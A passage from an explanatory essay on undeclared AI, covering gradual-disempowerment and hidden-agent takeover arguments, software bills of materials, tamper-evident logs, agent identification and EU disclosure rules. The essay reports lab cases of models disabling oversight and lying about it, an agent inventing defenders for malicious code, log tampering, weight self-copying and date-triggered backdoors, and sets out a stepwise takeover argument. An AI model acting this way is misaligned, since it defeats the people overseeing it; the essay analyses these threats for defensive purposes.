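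There is therefore good evidence that AI products share weaknesses, and most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed use only three model families. But most of this evidence comes from tests and simulations, not from live services failing at the same time. The idea that such a failure would be irreparable is conjecture.

### Losing control without an attack

A society could also lose control of its AI gradually, without any fault or attacker. This argument runs:

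1. Organisations use AI to improve whatever they can measure, such as profit or reported crime.
2. The harder AI pushes on a measure, the less the measure reflects what people want.
3. AI takes over so much work and decision-making that people lose the means to correct it.
4. No single step is alarming enough for people to stop the process in time.

The conclusion is that people permanently lose influence over their society.

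In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that trial and error works only for goals that can be measured quickly. It can find the message most likely to make Bob vote for Alice, but it can't establish whether voting for her would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano expects people to become richer for a while, so even experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

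In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues added an account of "gradual disempowerment", in which people would lose the means to object. According to the summary in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), AI would outcompete people for jobs and in making culture, and people would find it harder to keep society in line with their values as they became less central to it. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' work would have less reason to serve them. None of this requires an AI system to seek power. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that readers tend to mistake the argument for Christiano's story about AI that seeks influence.

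Undeclared AI matters most to the premise that people won't stop the process in time. Users can't object to a change in a feed's ranking weights if they never learn about it, whereas workers can see that a machine has taken their jobs. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, reordering a feed made people more hostile without detectably changing engagement, which is some evidence that engagement measures can miss such harm. Nobody has shown that many such effects add up to an irreversible loss of control.

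Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In Jedlička's view, a society's slide towards disaster would provoke serious opposition, and the resulting conflicts could slow or reverse it. Christiano had expected popular demands for reform, but thought they would be poorly directed and that any country that slowed down would fall behind. If the AI responsible is undeclared, it will be even harder to direct a protest at the right system.

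Tom Davidson gives another reply in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He argues that people would still own the companies and machines after AI had replaced their labour, so they would receive the income. This could leave a small group extremely powerful, but it wouldn't disempower everyone unless the AI was *misaligned*, meaning that it acted against its developers' or users' intentions. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond.

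Defenders of the argument answer that people can lose control of something they still own on paper. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over them. The example also counts against the defenders, because English kings lost their power partly through a civil war and an execution, which nobody could have overlooked. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, goes further than most defenders. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, he calls this gradual loss of control the "baseline scenario" even if AI does what its users and developers want.

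Part of this disagreement is about whose intentions count. A ranking system that keeps people scrolling may do exactly what the company that runs it intends, and users who don't know the system exists can't give it different instructions. Davidson's assurance that people would have truthful AI advisers is therefore less comforting for embedded components, which are usually designed to do what their installer wants.

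A shortage of measurements makes the dispute hard to settle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment, at least in military systems, still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes one for a person who relies on an AI adviser:

disempowerment = what the person could achieve alone − what they can expect to achieve with the adviser

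The formula measures both quantities against the person's original goals. If someone could score 70 points on those goals without the adviser but can expect only 55 after coming to depend on it, the loss is 15. Carroll and colleagues similarly judged simulated feeds by users' starting preferences. But the model assumes that the adviser doesn't change the person's goals, which a feed might do. The formula is also a definition, so it doesn't show how much power anyone has lost.

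### An AI system that hides where nobody looks

The most dramatic argument involves an AI system that deliberately uses hidden components:

1. Some AI system can plan and has aims that conflict with those of the people responsible for it.
2. It avoids detection when detection would get in its way.
3. People watch background components less closely than they watch AI agents.
4. It can operate through those components for long enough to gain decisive control.

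It would then have good reason to choose a route where nobody expects an agent, and people might discover it too late.

There is some evidence that AI systems evade oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of doing so. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the Mythos 5 agent invented people to defend its malicious code. As far as anyone knows, that agent was trying to complete an assigned task, so its behaviour is weaker evidence that an AI system would pursue a long-term aim of its own.

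Christiano suggests that such aims might arise because developers keep the systems that do well in training, and a system that sought influence would do well in order to gain it. He says he doesn't know how often this would happen. He expects such systems to behave well until a time when society couldn't recover from many of them failing together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

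But his account doesn't particularly suggest that a catastrophe would come from hidden components. He expects influence-seeking systems to start by providing useful services and giving sensible advice so that more people consult them. A popular assistant could do that more easily than a program nobody knows about.

Operating through hidden components would also require the capability to plan, some way to coordinate, and persistence through updates. Common components differ in how well they meet these requirements:

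| Component | Can it plan? | Can it coordinate with others? | Would it survive an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | Barely, since it only sorts messages | Not if the vendor replaces the model |
| Firmware in a small chip | Not by itself | Only with access to a network | It survives reinstalling the operating system, but not a clean firmware update |
| On-device language model | To a limited extent | Only through a program that runs it | Not if the vendor replaces the file |
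| AI agent inside a product | Yes | Yes, if it can send messages or share files | Only if it has saved something elsewhere |

The components that are easiest to overlook tend to be the least able to plan. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 GB, which a laptop's owner would probably notice. A small component could instead call a large model on a remote server, as some malware does, but the model's provider could then block those calls.

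The agents that broke into Hugging Face communicated through an unauthorised message board, so a channel for coordination can emerge without anyone planning it. Copies of one model might not need to communicate. If they all contained a backdoor triggered by the same date, they could act together. The shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured make similar behaviour plausible, but choosing the same wrong answer on a test is very different from carrying out a common plan.

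Persistence has the least evidence behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described a laboratory study in which a model copied what researchers had told it were its own code and weights to a new server. The report also said that AI agents couldn't yet operate independently for long periods. The Mythos 5 agent's 34-hour effort in July has made that judgement out of date, but it doesn't show that an agent could survive months of updates inside somebody else's product. Vendors replace models for commercial reasons, and doing so would remove a hidden agent they didn't know about, unless it had spread.

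Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks a broader version of this argument into six premises and multiplies his probabilities for them. He put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. These are personal judgements about advanced AI that makes plans and seeks power, wherever it runs. A version limited to hidden components would need extra premises, so its probability would be lower. For example, if five premises each had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%.

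### The case that visible agents are the greater danger

The AI agents that people knowingly use already have much of what a hidden component would lack. They can use the most capable models because the models run on the provider's servers. Users also give them access to files, email and payment accounts, which they need to be useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of an AI system's environment that affect how much harm a loss of control could do: how critical the systems it interacts with are, what it can reach, and what it is allowed to do. An agent that manages a company's cloud servers ranks far higher on all three than a model that sorts the company's email.

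Security experts seem to share this concern. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research, ranks rules for what AI agents may do third among the areas of work it considers. None of the top ten specifically concerns undeclared components. However, the paper focuses on securing advanced AI, which draws attention to agents, and some of its authors work for companies that sell related services.

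Conversational agents can also adapt to one person over many exchanges. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked for the exact words to send a romantic partner and appeared to copy them. A few later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

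The most common severe problem was a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the people giving feedback may have changed. Users rated these conversations higher than average, so a company that trained its chatbot only on their ratings could make the problem worse. The study mainly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts rarely show what users did next.

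Anthropic's researchers could do this study because chatbots, unlike most embedded components, leave transcripts. Visible agents may look more dangerous than hidden components partly because researchers have more evidence about them. The agents' capabilities and permissions are still a good reason to worry more about them, since these don't depend on how many incidents are discovered.

A visible agent could also create a hidden danger by planting code. If the maintainer had accepted the Mythos 5 agent's code, that code could have remained in the project after the institute shut the agent down. It would not have needed to contain any AI. Planted code is therefore a more plausible threat than an intelligent agent running in firmware, because the agent only has to be capable while it writes the code.

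## What component lists and logs can show

A company that suspects its software contains undeclared AI can compare the software with its component list or read logs of what the software did while running.

### The list of parts

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with partners from 13 other countries, describes 17 fields that every SBOM should have. Nine describe the list itself, such as its author and date, and eight describe each component. Here is an invented entry for the model that sorts messages in Dana's email program:

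| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | mail-sorter |
| Producer | Example Models Ltd |
| Version | 2.1 |
| Identifiers | The model's address in a public registry |
| Hash value and hash algorithm | A fingerprint of the file, and the method that produced it |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Dependency relationship | Included in the email program |

An SBOM doesn't have to come from the software's maker. A customer can run a tool on the finished program and list what it finds. CISA therefore asks whoever makes an SBOM to name the tool they used and to state whether they made the list before, during or after the *build*, the step that turns source code into a program that can run. A list made before the build comes from the developers' own files, so it may lack anything their pipeline adds later. A tool that examines the finished program can find such additions but has to infer what they are.

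A company can check an installed file against its entry in the list by comparing hashes, as pinning does with checksums. A mismatch may mean someone tampered with the file, or the maker released an update without a new list. This check works only if the list comes from a clean build. In October 2026 an attacker controlled LiteLLM's own release pipeline, so any SBOM the pipeline generated would have contained the malicious file's correct hash.

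The previous version of the guidance, from 2021, had no field for hashes and called only for the components that developers had chosen directly. The new version calls for every component, including indirect ones. CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a component not on the list is not in the product. Whoever writes the list should also state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. A vendor could still refuse to name the company that trained its model, but customers would know it was withholding the name.

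The guidance lets authors omit files that aren't code, so a vendor could classify a model file such as Chrome's weights.bin as data and leave it out. CISA counts AI systems among a product's possible components, so omitting the model would go against the purpose of the guidance, but perhaps not its wording.

### What the G7 adds for AI

In *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, published on 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group proposed 50 elements for AI systems in seven clusters.

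| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole system, including its components, its intended use and where its data goes |
| Models | 13 | Each model's producer, version, hash, training methods and known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Where the data came from, what it contains and how sensitive it is |
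| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The system-level cluster is probably the most useful for finding undeclared AI, because it includes the outside services that a system calls. If the maker of Dana's email program filled in this cluster honestly, it would include a model running on another company's servers. The models cluster can include a model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, companies could use the lineage to find products that contain modified copies.

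None of these elements is mandatory, and authors can fill in several of them with a link to a document. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for how much a system can decide on its own, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. Customers would have found it useful, since a spam filter and an AI agent differ mainly in what they can do on their own.

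### What a list can miss

An SBOM contains only what its author, or the author's tool, put into it. A signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since, but a signer can leave out a component they want to hide. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate problems, outside its minimum elements. It suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to look for unlisted components.

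Even an honest SBOM author can miss AI. A program may need only a few lines of web-request code to send text to a remote model, and most modern programs already contain such code. Other programs, such as Chrome and Cline's tampered release, fetch their AI later, so an accurate list of the original package would not include it. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every update, which would help only if vendors treated these downloads as updates.

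The list doesn't show hidden behaviour in a model's weights either. A backdoored model's entry can have the right name, producer and hash, because these identify the file without describing what it does. None of the 17 fields shows whether an AI agent wrote a component's code. If the maintainer of myNetwork had accepted the Mythos 5 agent's code, an SBOM would have listed myNetwork as an ordinary open-source project.

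An incomplete list can still be useful as evidence. A customer who finds an unlisted model can show that the vendor's list was wrong and ask why. Without a list, the customer has no statement from the vendor to disprove.

### How accurate the lists are

Most SBOM authors use automated tools, which often disagree. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application.

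*Mind the Gap* (Prado, 2026) looked for the causes of such differences. It compared the output of three popular SBOM tools on more than 3,000 JavaScript and Rust projects with the projects' *lockfiles*, which record the exact packages and versions that a build should use. Most of the differences were systematic. The tools were built on different assumptions about which packages to include and what to call them, so fixing bugs would not make their results match.

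Tools that read the same file can still give the same package different names. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that the tools Trivy and Syft named some Ruby packages differently because the lockfile included the type of processor. A company searching its lists for one name could miss a package listed under the other.

The tools are especially poor at identifying a component's supplier, which a customer would need to know to trace a model to its maker. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), every tool tested was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences. The lists were incomplete partly because the projects gave no explicit version for 74.4% of the dependencies the study detected.

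Many tools rely on package managers' records, so they can also miss software that someone installed by hand. *Software Dark Matter* describes a study of more than 3,500 images from Docker Hub, a public collection of ready-to-run software. About half contained at least one manually installed package, and well-known SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of these installations. The tools could miss a model file that a developer copies into a product for the same reason.

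Most of these mistakes are accidental, but an attacker could cause them deliberately. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes attacks that manipulate a component list by exploiting how tools read a project's files.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of hardware and software products to draw up an SBOM. *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* quotes the legal text, which requires the list to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". This minimum is close to the one in the 2021 American standard that CISA has just replaced. If a product's developers chose an agent framework that includes LiteLLM, for example, their list could name the framework but not LiteLLM.

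Manufacturers don't have to publish the list (recital 77 of the act, on EUR-Lex). Market surveillance authorities can request it, but Dana could not use the act to find out what her email program contains.

The SBOM duty also doesn't apply until December 2027, when NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says the full rules take effect. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the full rules unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

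According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the product can't perform one of its functions without that processing, and the manufacturer designed and developed the processing or is responsible for its design and development. A model that the email company built and runs to suggest replies would seem to qualify, but a general-purpose model that the company rents from an AI provider may not, because the provider designed it for many customers.

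### Logs at four layers

A *runtime log* records what software does, and when, while it is running. It can contain evidence of a component that nobody listed. Its contents depend on where the logging takes place.

| Layer | What it can reveal about an undeclared model | What it can miss | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | When a model file arrived, moved or disappeared | Whether any program used the file | Someone with administrator rights |
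| Process | Which program started another, and how much memory and processing power it used | A model running inside a familiar program | An administrator, or malware with the same rights |
| Network | Connections to an AI provider | On-device models, and the content of encrypted traffic | Whoever controls the router or firewall |
| Model call | The model's name, its input and its answer | Calls that bypass the logging | The company that keeps the log |

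File logs work best for large, unexpected files, such as the Chrome model that Hanff traced, and less well for small models that arrive inside routine updates.

A process log could have shown Cline's install script starting a second installation. Such a log is less useful for detecting a model that runs inside a browser, because it may list all the activity under the browser. Heavy use of the graphics processor may be a sign of a running model, but games and video editing cause it too.

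Network logs can reveal an agent's actions as well as its presence. Monitoring of outgoing data, for example, exposed the Mythos 5 agent's attack. A company can also search its logs for connections to AI providers, but if a vendor passes AI requests through its own servers, the customer's log will show only a connection to the vendor.

The model-call log is the most informative because it can contain everything the model received and returned. A company that runs a gateway such as LiteLLM can keep one itself. But for most embedded components, only the vendor could keep such a log, and the vendor may have a motive not to share it.

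Comparing logs from separate sources makes deception harder. To erase all evidence of a call to a remote model, an intruder might have to alter records on the computer, on the company's firewall and at the AI provider.

### Detecting changes to a log

An AI agent may try to tamper with logs, as some of OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026. A common way to make later changes detectable is a *hash chain*, in which the system computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

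hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is a cryptographic hash function. If someone changes entry 500 in a log of 10,000, the fingerprints of that entry and every later entry change. An auditor who has a copy of the last fingerprint can tell that the log has changed.

The auditor's copy is essential because an intruder who controls the machine can change entry 500 and recompute the later fingerprints in a fraction of a second, producing a valid chain. The system has to send its latest fingerprint regularly to a computer that the intruder doesn't control. If it does this every minute, the intruder can secretly rewrite at most the last minute of entries.

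Fingerprints can also be arranged in a tree, so that an auditor needs only about 20 of them to confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry. Public logs of website security certificates already work this way and help browser makers and site owners find improperly issued certificates.

A hash chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it, or whether the system left something out. A vendor that never logs its model calls can still have an intact chain.

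### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logging for *high-risk* systems, including many that companies use for hiring or credit scoring. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026.

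Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which events to record. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

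Article 12 doesn't mention protection against tampering. Technical standards could add detail, and VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft European standard covers how to choose which events to log. But *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither this standard nor its international counterpart was final. Only one of the act's harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by 21 October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

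The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Providers must keep logs for the same minimum period and give authorities access to them during an inquiry, according to datenschutz notizen.

Six months may be too short for a slow-acting fault. Facebook's ranking fault had no noticeable effect until about two years after it was introduced. By then, a company that kept logs for only the minimum period would have deleted those from the original change. The act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which can be longer. But an ordinary feed isn't normally a high-risk system, and neither is Dana's spam filter or autocomplete, so these duties wouldn't apply to most of the AI she encountered.

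### How agents identify themselves to websites

A website's owner can log every visit and still not know which visitors are AI agents. Browsers send a line of text that names the program, called a *user-agent string*, but an agent can send the same text as Chrome. Network addresses are harder to fake, but they help only if the agent's developer publishes them. A signed request is stronger evidence:

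1. The developer creates two linked cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request it sends.
3. The website checks the signature against the published key.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the developer's secret key, but not which customer sent the agent or whether the visit is harmless. A missing signature is weak evidence of an agent, since people's browsers don't normally sign their requests.

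At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that signed its requests. The index found that 21 agents had no documented default for disclosing that they are AI. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers and didn't test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose it without documenting that they do. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customers who deploy their agents.

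Some developers see no need for their agents to identify themselves. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant. It uses this to justify ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated visitors should avoid. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Browser Use, another agent in the index, advertises that it can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

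An AI agent can visit far more pages than a human assistant, and a website that can't identify the agent will struggle to report a fault to the agent's developer. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer warns that site owners can no longer distinguish people from legitimate agents or scrapers. Perplexity's comparison of agents to human assistants still has some merit, because a shop doesn't usually ask whether a customer or the customer's assistant is filling in a form.

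Signing could at least reduce the disadvantage of identifying an agent honestly, because the websites that Chen and colleagues tested were much more likely to accept agents that could prove their identity.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company has 100,000 computers, and 100 of them contain an undeclared agent. A detector catches 95% of the affected computers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The company then adds a second detector with the same error rates and investigates only the computers that both flag. These figures are invented:

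| | Computers | Flagged by one detector | Flagged by two independent detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 100 | 95 | About 90 |
| Without the agent | 99,900 | 999 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | | About 9% | About 90% |

With one detector, 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, or about 9%. Most alerts are false because unaffected computers outnumber affected ones by 999 to one. Scanners for backdoored models have the same problem when backdoors are rare.

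The second detector removes about 99% of the false alarms. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the work falls from about 182 hours to 17. However, the company now misses about ten affected computers instead of five. If it investigated every computer that either detector flags, it would find nearly all 100 affected ones, but it would also have to check almost 2,000 false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. But a photo editor with a declared AI model might trigger both a detector that looks for large model files and one that looks for heavy use of the graphics processor. If half of the first detector's false alarms also triggered the second, about 500 false alarms would remain, and only 15% of the alerts would be real.

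Signals from different layers, such as an unlisted program in the process log and an unexplained connection to an AI provider, are more likely to be independent. Two scans of the same files would add much less evidence. Accurate SBOMs would also help, because the company could exclude models that its vendors had declared.

### The privacy cost

Logs that can reveal an undeclared model also show what people do. A file log may contain the name of a medical letter, a process log can show when Dana starts work, and a network log shows which websites she visits. If she uses a work computer to ask a chatbot about her lease, a model-call log could show her employer the whole question. False alarms increase the intrusion, because in the example with one detector, investigators would examine 999 computers that had no undeclared agent. An employer that used AI to search the logs without telling staff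 would also be using undeclared AI.

A company can reduce the privacy risk of logging by collecting less. To find an unknown model, it may need only a program's name, a file's hash, the destination of a connection and the time. It could keep detailed logs on each employee's computer and send only alerts to the security team, although an intruder on that computer could then alter the details more easily. Replacing a short text entry with a hash may not hide it, because someone who suspects that it is a diagnosis can hash a list of 10,000 diagnoses and check for a match almost instantly.

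Some harms are visible only in the text. An investigator has to read a shopping assistant's answers to find out whether it promotes sponsored products, and Anthropic's researchers needed transcripts to look for conversations that could distort people's beliefs. A detailed record seems justified for an agent that can spend money or change files, because otherwise nobody may be able to reconstruct what it did. Keeping the full text of every email to monitor a spam filter would be harder to justify, since the filter's version, its decisions and when it made them would usually be enough to investigate why messages went missing.

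## What disclosure rules cover and leave out

Component lists and logs are mainly useful to companies and investigators. A disclosure law can require whoever makes or uses an AI system to inform the people it affects. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains four such duties:

1. Companies that provide AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI.
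2. Companies that provide systems for generating or altering images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it.
3. Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people into categories by their faces or voices, must tell those people.
4. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest that nobody has reviewed, must label them.

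The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how it interprets these duties. The Commission wrote them to help national authorities enforce the article consistently, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### Four conditions for the duty to tell people

The first duty applies only if a system meets four conditions, and each rules out some undeclared AI.

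| Condition | Examples that fail it |
|---|---|
| It is an AI system | Out-of-office replies and other messages that follow fixed rules |
| It is intended to interact | Spam filters, face recognition at a door |
| It interacts directly | A tool that helps a customer service employee write replies |
| It interacts with natural persons | Calls between two machines, industrial robots in a closed area |

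Interaction means a two-way exchange "with a genuine conversational or responsive character". In the Commission's view, spam filters don't qualify because they "just collect one-time feedback". The Commission also excludes recommender systems, automated translation, "text and code auto-completion techniques", and backend decision support when the user sees only the result.

The exclusion of autocomplete is the hardest to reconcile with the definition. The tool built by Jakesch and colleagues responded to each pause with a suggestion that the writer could accept or replace, which is arguably a responsive exchange. But the disclosure duty is mainly meant to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, and nobody thinks a person is finishing their sentences. The same reasoning applies to feeds. The disclosure duty therefore doesn't address the harm measured in the writing experiments,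 because participants knew they were using a tool but didn't know it had been set up to favor one side.

An AI agent that manages correspondence must now disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. This requirement applies only to direct interaction, so if an employee properly reviews the email to Dana and sends it, the supplier doesn't have to tell her that AI was involved. The Commission warns companies not to avoid disclosure by pointing to "the mere possibility" of human review, but Dana can't check whether anyone carefully reviewed an unlabelled email.

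If a provider doesn't know in advance whom its agent will meet, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever the agent is reasonably likely to interact with a person. Systems must also disclose that they are AI when asked, which is close to what Gausen and colleagues proposed.

Disclosure isn't required when it is obvious that a system is AI, but the Commission wants this exception limited to cases with "almost no doubt left". Its examples include coding assistants available only to professional developers and AI that only helps run a home appliance. A chatbot on a shop's help page doesn't qualify, since customers may think a person is answering.

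Another exclusion covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of researchers testing whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one. The AI accounts in the Zurich experiment on Reddit might also have qualified. The exclusion would not cover testing a commercial product on the public before its release.

### What content marking adds

The second duty covers some AI that never interacts with people, because it applies to the output. A provider can mark the output with a watermark, metadata or another method, and must also offer a way to detect the mark.

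The mark doesn't have to be visible. The act requires companies to inform people no later than their first exposure, but for marked content the Commission interprets this as the moment someone decides to check it and opens a detection tool. People who have no suspicions will never check, so they won't get the information from the mark.

Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, such as correcting grammar or adjusting colours, or of changes that don't substantially alter the original. The Commission draws the line at changes to a work's "meaning, style or intent". Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show where that line might fall:

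- Most of YouTube's unannounced edits would probably need no mark, because the Commission's list of exempt edits includes noise reduction and "sharpening for enhanced clarity". Warped ears would be harder to defend.
- Claude Haiku reversed a student's conclusion when Abdulhai and colleagues asked it to correct the grammar. That change would need a mark, whatever the user had requested.
- The feed that X assembles would not need one, because selecting or ranking existing posts creates no new content.

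Source code is also exempt, including the comments programmers write for one another. Very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, are exempt too, and this exemption probably covers many autocomplete suggestions.

A mark is also easy to misread. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) points out that a mark doesn't show whether content is accurate or lawful, and that unmarked content may still be AI-made, because ordinary processing can erase the mark or someone can remove it.

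The fourth duty does require a visible label, but not for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The reviewer must do more than check the spelling and must have the authority to reject the text. Many of the unlabelled newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues found would be lawful in the EU if an editor had reviewed them properly. If software rewrote a headline about an election and nobody reviewed it, the headline would seem to need a label. A rewritten headline about a games console might not, because its subject may not be a matter of public interest.

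### Calls, loans and job applications

The interaction duty doesn't cover the software that analyses Dana's calls to her bank. But if that software infers from her voice that she is angry, it is an emotion recognition system, and the bank must tell her it is in use. The definition covers only inferences from biometric data, so the bank probably wouldn't have to tell her about software that looked for anger in the transcript, even though she would see no difference between the two.

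Article 26 of the act covers more background software. Its eleventh paragraph, as reproduced by the European Commission, applies to the high-risk uses listed in the act, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring. Organisations that use such systems to make decisions about people, or to "assist in making decisions", must inform those people. The word "assist" extends this duty to the backend decision support that the Commission excludes from the interaction duty. A bank would still have to tell an applicant about a model if an employee followed the model's recommendation.

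The notice should state the system's purpose, the type of decision it makes, and the person's right to an explanation, according to a recital of the act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A separate paragraph requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

None of this applies until 2 December 2027. The amending law published on EUR-Lex exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must still bring theirs into line by August 2030, but a private bank that installs a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could use it for years without sending the notice. EU data protection law covers part of the gap, because it already requires organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

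### The ban on manipulation

Some AI is illegal even with a label. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

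1. Someone sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The ban covers hidden components as well as chatbots, and it applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques during training because they improve its performance. In principle, this could describe the simulated recommenders that Carroll and colleagues trained, which learned to move users towards more predictable tastes.

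Most of the influence measured in experiments would probably not meet all of these conditions. The third requires a substantial effect on a person's choices "rather than a minor influence". Piccardi and colleagues produced only a small change in feelings towards the other party, which would be unlikely to qualify. The shopping chatbot tested by Salvi and colleagues had a much larger effect, but the harm, buying the wrong ebook, would hardly be significant.

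This is a serious limit for undeclared AI, whose effect may be tiny for each person but large in total. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that authorities can consider a harm's scale and cumulative effects, but that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. In the formula harm = N × e × T, a company could have an enormous N and still stay within the law because e is small. The high threshold has a purpose, since a ban on every slight nudge would catch ordinary advertising.

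### What platforms must explain about feeds

The EU regulates feeds mainly through another law, the Digital Services Act. As quoted in the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 also requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling.

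The explanation goes in the terms and conditions, which the Commission considers insufficient on their own for telling people about a chatbot. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students joined an invented social network whose terms demanded their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause.

Even a diligent reader wouldn't learn very much from these disclosures. Platforms must give reasons for the relative importance of the main parameters, but Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* explains that they don't have to list every parameter or say how they weight each one, so platforms can change the weights without announcing it.

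The unprofiled feed is more useful because people can compare it with the profiled one. Dana could open both and see which posts appear in only one. It is weaker as a remedy, since switching X's algorithm off barely changed political attitudes in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

### American and Chinese rules

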